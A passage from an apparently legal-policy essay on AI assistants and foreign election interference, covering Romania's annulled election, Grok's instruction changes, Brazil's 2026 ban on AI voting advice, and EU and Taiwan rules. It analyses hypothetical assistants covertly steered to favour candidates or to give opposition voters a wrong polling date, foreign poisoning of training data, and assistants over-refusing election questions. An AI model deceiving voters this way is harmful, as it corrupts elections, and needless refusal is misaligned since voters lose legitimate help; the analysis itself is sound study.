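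An assistant's answer is easier to defend than a broadcast because the user asked for it. Article 19 protects the right to seek information as well as to receive it, and a voter who types a question is seeking it. Radio listeners also chose to listen, sometimes at considerable risk, but they couldn't choose the subject. The request doesn't excuse every answer, because someone who asks Gemini which party suits her has not asked for the American government's opinion.

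A station sends everyone the same message, while an assistant replies to each person privately. Soviet officials could listen to Radio Liberty, record it and publish a rebuttal, but the Hungarian government can't overhear a conversation with Gemini. This counts against the assistant, because part of the case for tolerating foreign speech is that opponents can answer it. However, private replies are easier to correct if the developer has kept records of them. A radio station that broadcasts the wrong polling date can't ensure that the same people hear the correction, whereas the developer can find the users who received the wrong date and send each of them the right one before the vote.

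**Personal tailoring** arouses more suspicion than the evidence supports, since it added little to the models' effect in the British persuasion experiments. The greater danger is that it allows contradictory promises to different groups. A state-run station that promised farmers higher food prices and city dwellers lower ones would soon be ridiculed, because both groups could hear it. An assistant under a government's direction could make both promises and nobody might notice. So tailoring also counts against the assistant, mainly because it makes deception harder to detect.

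**Ease of blocking** makes it harder for the target state to say that it has lost control. Radio was difficult to keep out, as the thousand Soviet jamming stations suggest, and satellite television wasn't much easier. When Egypt took Al Jazeera off its state-owned satellites during the 2011 uprising, the channel kept broadcasting on other companies' satellites. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually tell which country its users are in and cut them off. OpenAI did so in Italy for about a month in 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. But some people get round such blocks by disguising their location, and nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded to their computers.

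Blocking an assistant also deprives a country of much more than blocking a broadcaster does. European viewers who lost RT still had hundreds of other news sources, whereas people who lose a popular assistant also lose a translator, a tutor and a programming tool. A government that objects only to the election advice therefore has good reason to regulate the assistant's political answers and leave its other uses alone.

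## Five cases judged from start to finish

Five cases show how the tests work together. The first happened in the Netherlands in 2025. The other four are hypothetical, though some closely resemble real events.

### Case 1: an unplanned skew towards two parties (real)

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, four assistants put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of test cases, roughly four times as often as they should have. Nobody knows whether real voters followed such advice. The small parties that the assistants hardly ever named had the most to lose, because a Dutch party needs about 70,000 votes for a seat and losing a few thousand could leave it just short.

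No state appears to be responsible. The companies are American and French, and there is no sign that either government asked for the skew. That is enough to decide the case, but the later steps would lead to the same result, since voters were free to ignore the advice and an unnoticed mistake isn't a lie. The skew was harmful, but the non-intervention rule doesn't cover it.

Proof that a government, not necessarily the developer's own, had planted the skew would change this conclusion. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*, points out that a foreign actor could poison the data that models learn from. If a third country had filled the web with pages tying every right-wing opinion to the PVV, a deception test based on secrecy would count that as intervention. Current law probably would not, because the pages would only have persuaded people.

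### Case 2: a secret order to favour a candidate abroad (hypothetical)

Three weeks before a presidential election with 20 million voters, officials in an AI developer's home state order it to make its assistant favour the opposition candidate. The company adds an instruction that applies only to users in the target state. The assistant says nothing false, but it dwells on the candidate's successes and the president's failures, and nobody tells users why.

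Audits before and after the order would probably reveal the change. In the persuasion experiments, a model told to campaign moved an evenly divided electorate by about 5 points on average. According to Erikson, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the British local elections of May 2026. At those rates, the order would move about 50,000 votes, enough to overturn a lead of up to half a percentage point.

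The home state is responsible, because it gave the instruction. The complaint is weaker on coercion, because most governments that address the point distinguish coercion from persuasion. Bayer would define coercion more broadly, to include any politically motivated conduct that has the same effect as force. He also cites the legal scholar Andreas von Arnauld, who thinks supporting a foreign opposition can become coercive when it breaks the target state's own law. Many countries ban foreign help to campaigns, so this view could make the instruction unlawful. But it would also let the target state set the international rule. A government could make even modest help count as coercion by banning foreigners from helping its critics.

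The order passes a deception test based on falsehood but fails one based on secrecy. So under current law it is interference by a state, but probably not unlawful intervention. The target state can still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats.

If the officials had privately offered to withdraw the instruction in return for a concession, it would have become extortion, and the verdict would probably be the opposite.

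### Romania's annulled election

The closest real event to a secret order is Romania's 2024 presidential election, although it involved TikTok accounts and not an assistant. Călin Georgescu, an independent forecast to win 4 to 10% of the vote, won the first round on 24 November with nearly 23%. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign.

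According to Kleczkowska's *The Russian Disinformation Campaign During the Romanian Presidential Elections* (2025), these reports described 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active two weeks before the vote, and almost 800 that a "foreign state" had created in 2016. Kleczkowska identifies the state as Russia. GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* reports that Russia denied any involvement and TikTok denied favouring Georgescu. On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election.

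The court applied Romanian law. Article 146(f) of the constitution gives it the task of ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises what the Romanian judges found wrong:

- Material promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that the election law requires.
- The misuse of platforms' algorithms and artificial intelligence had put the other candidates at a disadvantage.
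- Georgescu had declared no spending at all, on a campaign that must have cost a good deal.

The judges also invoked national sovereignty. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, traces this to Article 2 of the constitution, which the judges took to require fair and transparent elections. This requirement is distinct from one state's duty to respect another's sovereignty.

The court did not find that Russia, or any other state, had breached the non-intervention rule. It could annul the election without knowing who was behind the accounts, because unlabelled advertising and undeclared spending break Romanian law whoever pays for them. Bayer is too loose in attributing the annulment to violations "resulting from foreign interference". In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said that, strictly from a legal standpoint, the decision had not rested directly on Russian interference,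 but that this didn't mean Russia had made no attempt (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026). He said the grounds were opaque campaign funding and promotion and the abuse of social networks (Nitu, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, 2026).

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's challenge because the treaty right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president isn't part of one. The court never decided whether the annulment was justified, so its ruling didn't settle the international question either.

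Kleczkowska argues that Russia did breach the rule. She would judge coercion by which values a campaign affected, how many people it reached, and how far a lack of accurate information limited their choices. She also treats the gap between the forecasts and the result as evidence that the campaign changed the outcome. The gap is striking, but ordinary enthusiasm for an outsider, rather than covert promotion, could explain some or all of it. The court made findings about how the campaign was run but did not apply them to Russia, as she does.

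She concedes that the declassified documents may not be enough to attribute the campaign to Russia. Without attribution there is no Russian breach, so the claim fails at that step on the published evidence. Two years after the annulment, there was still no report on it, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).

### Case 3: an owner acting alone (hypothetical)

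The owner of a private AI company admires a party in another country. Without consulting any government, he has his engineers instruct the assistant to speak well of the party to voters there. Those voters could receive the same answers as in the case of the secret order, with the same effect on the election result. But no state is responsible, so the non-intervention rule doesn't apply, however harmful his conduct. Bayer calls the lack of an international remedy an accountability gap.

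Elon Musk's support for the far-right AfD is the obvious comparison. In December 2024, two months before Germany's election, he wrote on X that "Only the AfD can save Germany" (DW). In January he promoted the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, in a livestream (Hürriyet Daily News, *Musk promotes German far-right leader in latest European intervention*). Friedrich Merz, the conservative leader who later became chancellor, called the endorsement "interfering and presumptuous" (Fortune, 2024). The Social Democrats' co-leader, Lars Klingbeil, accused both Musk and Vladimir Putin of trying to influence the election (Fortune, 2024).

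Klingbeil's comparison makes political sense, but Putin heads a state and Musk was a private citizen when he made the endorsement. The German government was more restrained. Its spokeswoman said freedom of expression also applied to X, but that the platform's development under Musk worried the government, according to The Express Tribune. German law also allows the press to support candidates, according to DW. The AfD was polling at about 19% when Musk endorsed it and won 20.8% in February, a small rise that might have happened without the endorsement.

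Musk joined Donald Trump's new administration in January 2025, with a month of the German campaign left. Bayer argues that lawyers must then separate what Musk did as an official from what he did privately or as head of X. The same distinction could reverse the verdict on the hypothetical owner. If he gave the instruction as a government official, his state would be responsible for the answers. They would then count as intervention under a test of secrecy, though probably still not under current law.

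Musk endorsed the AfD under his own name, but a change to an assistant's answers is harder to see. Grok's answers have changed abruptly several times. In February 2025 users found that it had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. In July a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates. That month xAI also instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then produced antisemitic posts, and the company withdrew the instruction. Erikson cites Grok as an extreme example of how an owner's choices can change an assistant.

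The episode closest to foreign politics came in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Days earlier, the American government had admitted white South Africans as refugees, and Trump had said they were victims of genocide. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing the instructions. Nobody has shown that American officials asked for the change, and an answer that agrees with a government is not evidence that the government ordered it.

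None of these changes made the assistant tell foreign voters which party to vote for. But the July change to its answer about Western civilisation shows that an owner who dislikes a political answer can have it replaced overnight.

### Case 4: open compliance with a censorship law (hypothetical)

An assistant from a country with strict censorship is popular in the Philippines. That country's law forbids AI companies to mention, at home or abroad, a bribery investigation into a port that the country financed. A candidate for the Philippine presidency approved the port. When voters ask about her, the assistant describes her career and adds that its home country's law restricts what it can say about the port.

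Omitting the investigation helps the candidate, although voters who read a Philippine newspaper will know about it anyway. The home state is responsible for the omission because its law requires it, even when the company operates abroad. China's rules on generative AI don't apply to services abroad.

Filipinos remain free to look elsewhere, so there is no coercion. Deception is also hard to argue, because voters learn from the notice that something is missing and whose law is the reason. This depends on the notice appearing in the answer, where it gives voters reason to check, since almost nobody would learn of the gap from a clause in the terms of service.

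The result is lawful influence, though Filipinos have good reason to resent it. Erikson warns that the American government could interfere in foreign elections through legislation as well as orders. A law that a parliament passed a month before the Philippine vote would certainly look suspicious, but a bad motive alone wouldn't make the omission coercive.

The verdict could change if much of the electorate had no other realistic source of political information. Suppose most Filipinos could afford only a phone plan that gave free access to this assistant and nothing else. The home state's law would then determine what those voters could find out about a candidate, which is much closer to taking control of the election. Telling them that something was missing would help little, because they couldn't look for it elsewhere.

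### Case 5: the wrong polling date (hypothetical)

An assistant relying on an old web page tells voters in the target state that the election is on Monday, when it is on Sunday. Muse Spark made a similar error in the American audit. At this stage no state is involved and nobody means to mislead, so the error is harmful but falls outside the non-intervention rule, no matter how many people it keeps from voting.

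A week before polling day, officials in the home state learn of the error. They order the developer to correct the date for most users but to keep the wrong one for people who have told the assistant they support the opposition. From then on, the home state is responsible for the false answers. If the officials had kept quiet, the answers would have remained attributable only to the developer, and the target state could have relied only on the disputed duty to prevent harm.

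The order could be about as effective as a modest persuasion campaign. Suppose that 2.6 million of the country's 20 million voters consult the assistant, a tenth of them ask when to vote, and half of those support the opposition. The order then puts 130,000 opposition voters at risk. If one in five relies on the answer, 26,000 lose their votes. That hurts the opposition as much as if 13,000 of its supporters had switched sides.

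Choosing victims by district would be far less effective. In districts where the opposition has 60% of the vote, 10,400 of 26,000 lost votes would come from the other side, for a net effect of 5,200. An assistant is more dangerous here than a leaflet or a radio broadcast because users may tell it how they plan to vote.

The order is coercive because it takes votes away from people without changing their minds, and it is deceptive because the officials know the date is wrong. The home state's best defence would be that the number is too small, since 130,000 people are less than 1% of the electorate and New Zealand's example refers to a "significant part" of it. That defence is weak if attempts count, because the officials targeted every opposition supporter who might ask. Of the five cases, only this one clearly amounts to unlawful intervention under current law, at least as most governments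 describe it.

Evidence that the officials believed the date was right would probably reverse the verdict. For example, they might have missed an announcement that the vote had moved and ordered the developer to give everyone the old date. The voters would lose just as much, but most definitions of coercion that address intent would not cover an honest mistake.

### The five verdicts

The verdicts apply current law, without the proposed deception test.

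| Case | State responsible? | Coercive? | Deceptive? | Verdict | Fact that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unplanned skew (real) | No | No | No | Harmful but unregulated by the rule | A government planted the skew; unlawful only under the deception test |
| 2. Secret order (hypothetical) | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if secrecy is enough | Interference, but probably not unlawful | Officials offered to stop in return for a concession |
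| 3. Owner acting alone (hypothetical) | No | No | Possibly, but by a private person | Harmful but unregulated by the rule | The owner acted as a government official; unlawful only under the deception test |
| 4. Open censorship (hypothetical) | Yes, if the law covers answers abroad | No | No | Lawful influence | Many voters have no other source of political information |
| 5. Wrong date, by mistake (hypothetical) | No | No | No | Harmful but unregulated by the rule | A state knowingly orders the developer to keep the wrong date |
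| 5. Wrong date, on a state's order (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlawful intervention | The officials believed the date was right |

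## What national election law can require of a foreign assistant

In most of the five cases, the target state had no claim under international law, but it could still have passed its own law. A state can regulate what foreign companies offer on its territory without showing that another state has done anything wrong. German carmakers, for example, have to fit the headlights that American rules require on cars they sell in the United States.

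A national law can also be much simpler than the non-intervention rule. It could cover a skew that nobody intended, such as the Dutch one, and a company whose owner acts alone, without any government's control.

National election law is weakest when it has to be enforced abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that states have wide freedom to make rules about events abroad, but can't exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. Brazil may forbid ChatGPT to recommend a candidate to Brazilians, but its officials can't enforce the ban in the United States without US permission.

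### Brazil's ban on voting advice

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections, judges disputes, and fills in the details of election law by resolution before each vote. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the election lawyer Fernando Neisser says Brazil gave judges the job of running elections in 1932 because people suspected politicians of fraud.

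On 2 March 2026, seven months before the presidential election, the judges unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Its Article 28, § 1-C, forbids companies that offer AI systems to do any of the following, even if the user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances;
- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including through automated replies.

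Two further items ban sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to prevent algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) also describes the aim as protecting voters' free choice. Neither account mentions foreign governments, and the ban applies equally to Brazilian and foreign assistants.

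Brazil's rule against AI assistants telling people how to vote covers good advice as well as bad. An assistant that correctly matched a voter's views to a party would break it as clearly as one that sent left-wing voters to a right-wing candidate. The same resolution exempts private messages between individuals from the campaign rules, so a Brazilian's cousin may give her voting advice on WhatsApp that ChatGPT may not give.

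The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking the ban, and Neisser explains that a resolution can't create a new one. The lawyer Diogo Rais says in AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) that the court could order a daily fine, but the amount isn't fixed in advance and a company could challenge it. The judges did make platforms jointly liable for failing to remove AI-made content that lacks a label or breaks the resolution's other bans. That provision concerns content that somebody publishes or shares, so it probably doesn't cover an assistant's private reply.

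The court's authority is also open to dispute. Law professor Ana Paula de Barcellos told Courthouse News that AI in campaigns is "largely uncharted territory" because no statute deals with it clearly. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) notes that the court's rules define artificial intelligence but not chatbots, and that a general AI bill has stalled in the lower house of Congress.

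### What the assistants did next

AFP tested the rule within weeks by asking chatbots who the best candidates were, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" put Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema on top, although Freitas had ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or was left out. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. That is no defence, because the rule applies even when users ask.

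A Rio research institute ran a larger comparison. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) put a dozen questions to seven assistants in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The questions included whom to vote for and which candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. Researchers used new free accounts and started a new conversation for each question. The share of answers that ranked candidates went up:

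| Assistant | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **78%** |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without it, the average falls slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI refused all election questions in March, but Meta replaced the underlying model in April and the refusals disappeared. A company can evidently undo its compliance by accident when it updates a product. The other assistants' changes could be chance, since each gave only about a dozen answers.

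The percentages also depend on a strict reading of the ban. No court had yet interpreted it, so ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates as ranking, whatever the criterion. In one of its examples, Claude declined to name a best candidate and then summarised the polls, starting with Lula. A newspaper would print the same summary without anyone calling it a recommendation. Another question asked only who the candidates were, and any answer to that has to put somebody first.

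Other tests measured accuracy. Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Ekō asked four assistants the same 25 questions, using a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter profile. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reports that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Some answers still recommended candidates, and some changed with the user's politics. In September Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reported on a test by the research centre InternetLab. The test found that AI tools had reinforced distrust of the electoral system, a problem that banning recommendations does not address.

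Two days before the first round on 4 October, a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that assistants were avoiding recommendations. But they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both, according to Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. A more likely explanation is that Lula was the sitting president. Even so, the ban on prioritising candidates might cover this ordering if read literally, and alphabetical order would raise the same problem by putting Bolsonaro first every time.

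The assistants seem to have become more careful between April and October, although the tests used different questions. Brazil's ban may not be the reason, because ChatGPT's recommendations also fell steeply during 2026 in Spain, which had no similar ban.

### How Brazil enforced its rules

The court relied first on compliance plans, which the resolution requires companies to file with measurable targets and deadlines. TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026), an order of 27 July, includes generative AI among the services covered. *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições* (Sacchitiello, 2026) reports that the duty applies to companies with more than five million users in Brazil. Eleven platforms filed documents, and *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the plans included ways to avoid recommending a vote. A company that doesn't file can't register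 to sell political advertising, which is a real threat to a social network but not to an assistant that carries no such advertising.

In its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed on 16 August, OpenAI accepts that the duty to have safeguards against voting recommendations applies to ChatGPT, including its web search, but warns that its safeguards don't remove every risk. It also disclaims responsibility for content that outside companies' apps display inside ChatGPT. That could leave a gap, since a voter who gets a recommendation from such an app will probably think it came from ChatGPT.

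In March, Neisser said that the court lacked the working relationship with OpenAI that it had with social networks, and that one would probably come too late for this election. The court and OpenAI later agreed to cooperate against election disinformation, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE e OpenAI firmam parceria para reforçar combate à desinformação nas eleições*.

Prosecutors took a harder line. Under MPF's 2026 agreement with ITS Rio, the *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica*, they receive the institute's test reports and contact any AI provider that breaks the rules. According to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, by early September they had opened a procedure on suspected breaches by generative AI companies and had asked the court what it had learned from its meetings with those companies.

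The toughest action came before the run-off between Lula and Bolsonaro. Lula's coalition complained that Meta was restricting the reach of its posts, and the full court confirmed 17 interim orders against the company, backed by daily fines. On 22 October prosecutors asked the court to fine Meta for disobeying, citing problems with its AI and its distribution of political content. The fine could reach R$1 million a day (Fontes, 2026, *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE*). The next day a judge gave X and Meta 24 hours to explain their use of AI and their alleged favouring of pro-Bolsonaro profiles (Mendes, 2026, *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*). After the run-off, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge handling the coalition's case, found that Meta had complied late and only in part (TSE, 2026, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*). He upheld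 part of the claim and supported a fine.

That case is a poor test of the ban on voting advice because Meta's AI tool was only one of its several subjects, but it does show how much a local office matters. The defendant was Meta's Brazilian subsidiary, which has staff and assets within the court's reach, whereas OpenAI's plan came from a company in San Francisco. Michelotti and Dourado say one gap in the rules is small firms that offer AI services without a representative in Brazil and whose origins are hard to trace.

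Brazil can take stronger action against companies that ignore its courts. In 2024 its Supreme Federal Court blocked X nationwide for more than five weeks, until the company appointed a legal representative and paid its fines. The block worked because X wanted its Brazilian users back. A developer that earns nothing in Brazil has less reason to comply, and a block also cuts off everyone who used the service for other purposes.

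### The European Union's indirect approach

The European Union has no equivalent of Brazil's ban, although the Dutch data protection authority's warning shows that regulators there share the concern. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. It doesn't prohibit such systems, but it requires their providers to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

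A general assistant may well fall outside that wording. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies, including in instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for tasks ranging from translation to programming, and doesn't present it as a way to influence voters. If a party turned the same model into a campaign chatbot, that chatbot would probably be high-risk. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as a separate concept from intended purpose, although one can argue that a developer who knows that many people ask for voting advice, and trains the model how to reply, has accepted that use.

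The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for election systems. Until then, even a chatbot built to win votes doesn't have to meet them. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover an assistant that deliberately gave opposition voters the wrong polling date. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also already assess large-scale risks, and the EU's code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one.

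The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies more directly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes", or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service. The Commission has designated Google Search and X, so the law can cover the AI summaries in Google Search and Grok's role on X. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the assistant.

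A standalone assistant is harder to classify, because the law was written for services that carry or search other people's content. ChatGPT's web search resembles a search engine and had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold for designation. An answer that ChatGPT gives from its training alone is less like a search result. If the Commission designated only the search function, two replies to the same voter could fall under different rules.

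Neither EU law requires an assistant to stay silent about parties. A company could satisfy the Digital Services Act by testing its assistant's answers before an election, correcting any skew and directing voters to official information. These measures would suit an unplanned skew like the Dutch one. Both laws also require many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators have someone to contact.

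### Taiwan's restriction on Chinese assistants

Some governments restrict an assistant because of where it comes from. In early 2025, Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, under a policy against Chinese technology products in the public sector. Its main stated reason was information security, including the risk that data would reach China, rather than protecting elections, even though Taiwan has long accused China of trying to influence its votes.

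Taiwan's ban on civil servants using DeepSeek at work wouldn't do much to protect elections, because the public can still ask it about candidates at home. In November 2025 the country's National Security Bureau also warned the public about the content of several Chinese assistants, including answers that presented Taiwan as part of China, but it didn't ban the assistants nationwide.

A model's country of origin is a reasonable basis for regulating data, because Chinese law can oblige a company to hand over what it holds, but it is a poor basis for regulating political answers. In the audits, a model's home country did not predict its reliability or politics well, and a ban on Chinese assistants would not have affected the Dutch skew.

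### What these rules cost

Voters lose useful help when a company responds to a vague ban by refusing too many questions. In ITS Rio's March test, Meta AI scored best by refusing to discuss the election at all. Yet chatbots can teach people about politics as well as a web search does. Brazil's ban on indirect favouring gives a cautious company a reason to refuse even a voter who asks which candidates support a tax cut, though she isn't asking whom to vote for.

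Brazil has filled part of the gap with its electoral court's assistant, ChatVote, which answers questions about polling places, biometric registration and the election calendar, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026). ChatVote protects voters from the most serious mistakes, such as going to the wrong polling place, but doesn't help them compare the candidates.

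Over-blocking may also favor famous candidates, because a voter who gets no answer falls back on the names she already knows. But letting assistants answer freely doesn't necessarily help lesser-known candidates, since ITS Rio found that assistants rarely mentioned candidates with little support in the polls.

João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that compliance could require structural changes to AI systems, because it would be hard to make a separate version of a model for one election. Retraining a model for one election would be hard, but developers can also adapt its answers with a country-specific instruction. This takes less work, though an instruction that is too broad makes unnecessary refusals more likely.

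Foreign companies and their governments may call these rules censorship. In a July 2025 letter, Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, complained of Brazilian court orders against American social networks and demanded an end to the trial of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. That December, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Both episodes came before Brazil's ban on voting advice, but they suggest the retaliation a government might face for enforcing such a rule. A tariff meant to change how another country runs its courts or elections looks more like extortion than anything a chatbot has told a voter does, although the Nicaragua judgment makes economic pressure hard to challenge.

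The censorship complaint is weak where a rule treats all parties alike and affects only users in the country that made it. Brazil's ban on recommendations doesn't stop an American from asking ChatGPT about Lula. The complaint is much stronger against the ban on "disfavouring" a candidate. An accurate account of a politician's criminal conviction disfavours him, and a government could use that wording to keep true criticism out of an assistant's answers. Human rights treaties allow limits on expression to protect other people's rights, but only where the law is clear and the limit is necessary and proportionate. By that standard, it is hard to defend banning an assistant from giving opinions even when users ask for them, while newspapers may publish theirs.

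A narrower law could require assistants to give correct voting information, disclose any instruction that favours a party and let independent researchers test the answers before an election. It would address the secret order and the wrong polling date without regulating what an assistant may say about a candidate. Some bad advice would remain, and regulators would need access to company records to find a hidden instruction. A company with no office in the country could refuse that access as easily as it could ignore Brazil's ban.

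## Adapting political answers to each country

A developer can give voters in different countries different political answers even if no law requires it. It first works out where the user is, usually from the internet address, the account's country and the language setting. These signals can mislead, since a Dutch woman who lives in London and votes by post in Dutch elections looks British. The developer can then add a hidden instruction for users in that country, steer web searches towards local sources, filter some questions before they reach the model, or train the model further on local examples. In the compliance plan it filed with Brazil's electoral court, Google lists instructions, trusted sources, filters and further training among its general controls for Gemini. It also says that it offers its services worldwide while taking into account each country's laws and the demands of local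 authorities.

Deciding what the adapted answers should aim for is harder, because fairness to every party means different things in a country with two big parties, a country with fifteen, and a country where the government has banned the opposition.

### Why no version is fully neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) that no developer can make an assistant completely neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. The idea of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. Nobody can fully verify that an assistant is neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hard to know. Human biases also enter the model through its training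 text and people's ratings of its replies, and a model that is neutral on average can still give an individual voter a biased answer.

Their point about silence matters most in an election, where refusing to answer can help well-known parties. The lack of a neutral midpoint matters less, because an assistant can report what fifteen parties want without taking a position between them. It still has to choose which issues to cover, and an answer limited to taxes and immigration puts a farmers' party at a disadvantage.

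Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality would be desirable, since it might require an assistant to repeat poor information for the sake of balance. But they think neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Applied to a request for voting advice, these would work roughly as follows:

| Technique | What the voter gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Leaves her without help |
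| Avoidance | Related facts, such as how the voting system works | May frustrate her, and the choice of facts can carry a bias |
| Reasonable pluralism | The case for every reasonable option | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and the answer gets long |
| Output transparency | A recommendation labelled as biased | The label doesn't remove the bias |
| Uniform neutrality | Roughly the same answer as users with other backgrounds | Gives her less control |
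| Reflective neutrality | An assistant that shares her leaning | Is unfair to other views |
| System transparency | An assistant with a published leaning | The leaning remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice among assistants that differ | Is harder to understand |

A model that avoids giving a political opinion can still favor one side. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%. The reply is factual, but it may seem to endorse that figure, which would help the government that set it.

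Uniform neutrality shows most clearly why adaptation is difficult. Fisher and colleagues define it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

where M is the assistant, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. If K places the user in Amsterdam and L places her in Budapest, good answers about parties can't be the same, because the parties are different. The developer has to decide what should stay constant instead. It might be the amount of space each side gets, the refusal to recommend anyone, or the method of matching voters to parties.

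### One question under five designs

Suppose a Dutch voter tells an assistant that she wants lower taxes, more nurses and less immigration, and asks who she should vote for. The assistant's answer depends on which of five designs the developer has chosen.

Under a single global standard of balance, the developer trains one model to treat opposing views alike and gives it the same instructions in every country. The voter gets arguments for and against each of her three wishes, perhaps with a few parties as examples. Outsiders can test the model in any country against the same published rule, and no government gets a special version. But a model can treat left and right equally and still ignore most parties. The examples will tend to be the best-known parties, as they were in the Dutch audit.

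Refusing political questions in every country is simpler. Google came close to this in 2024, when Gemini began to answer questions about parties, candidates and politicians with a preset message. TechCrunch reported that the restriction was already in place in the United States and was spreading to India and other major countries with elections ahead. The Dutch voter couldn't get a skewed recommendation, but she also couldn't use the assistant to find out which parties want to hire more nurses. A filter that blocks political questions needs local knowledge too. If it recognises only the names of large parties, it will block questions about the PVV and let through questions about a small local party. It may also miss a question like hers, which names no party.

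A developer can instead refuse only where the law demands it. The Dutch voter then gets advice, but a Brazilian who asks the same question doesn't, because Brazil bans voting recommendations by AI systems. The developer has to detect where each user is and maintain a rule for each country. This approach respects national authorities' decisions about their own elections without affecting voters elsewhere. But a Brazilian can disguise her location and get the recommendation anyway. A more serious problem is that some laws protect rulers from criticism, and a developer that obeys every national law will help those rulers. If it obeys only some laws, it needs to publish its reason for treating them differently.

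The assistant can give the Dutch voter the most useful answer if its developer measures balance against the parties in her own country. The developer collects every party's positions from its programme or established voting guides, updates them before each election, and has the assistant compare them with what the user wants. The developer then tests the assistant with voter profiles spread evenly across the parties. If no party offers all three things the Dutch voter wants, the assistant can tell her which parties match her on taxes and immigration and which promise more nurses, and ask what matters most to her.

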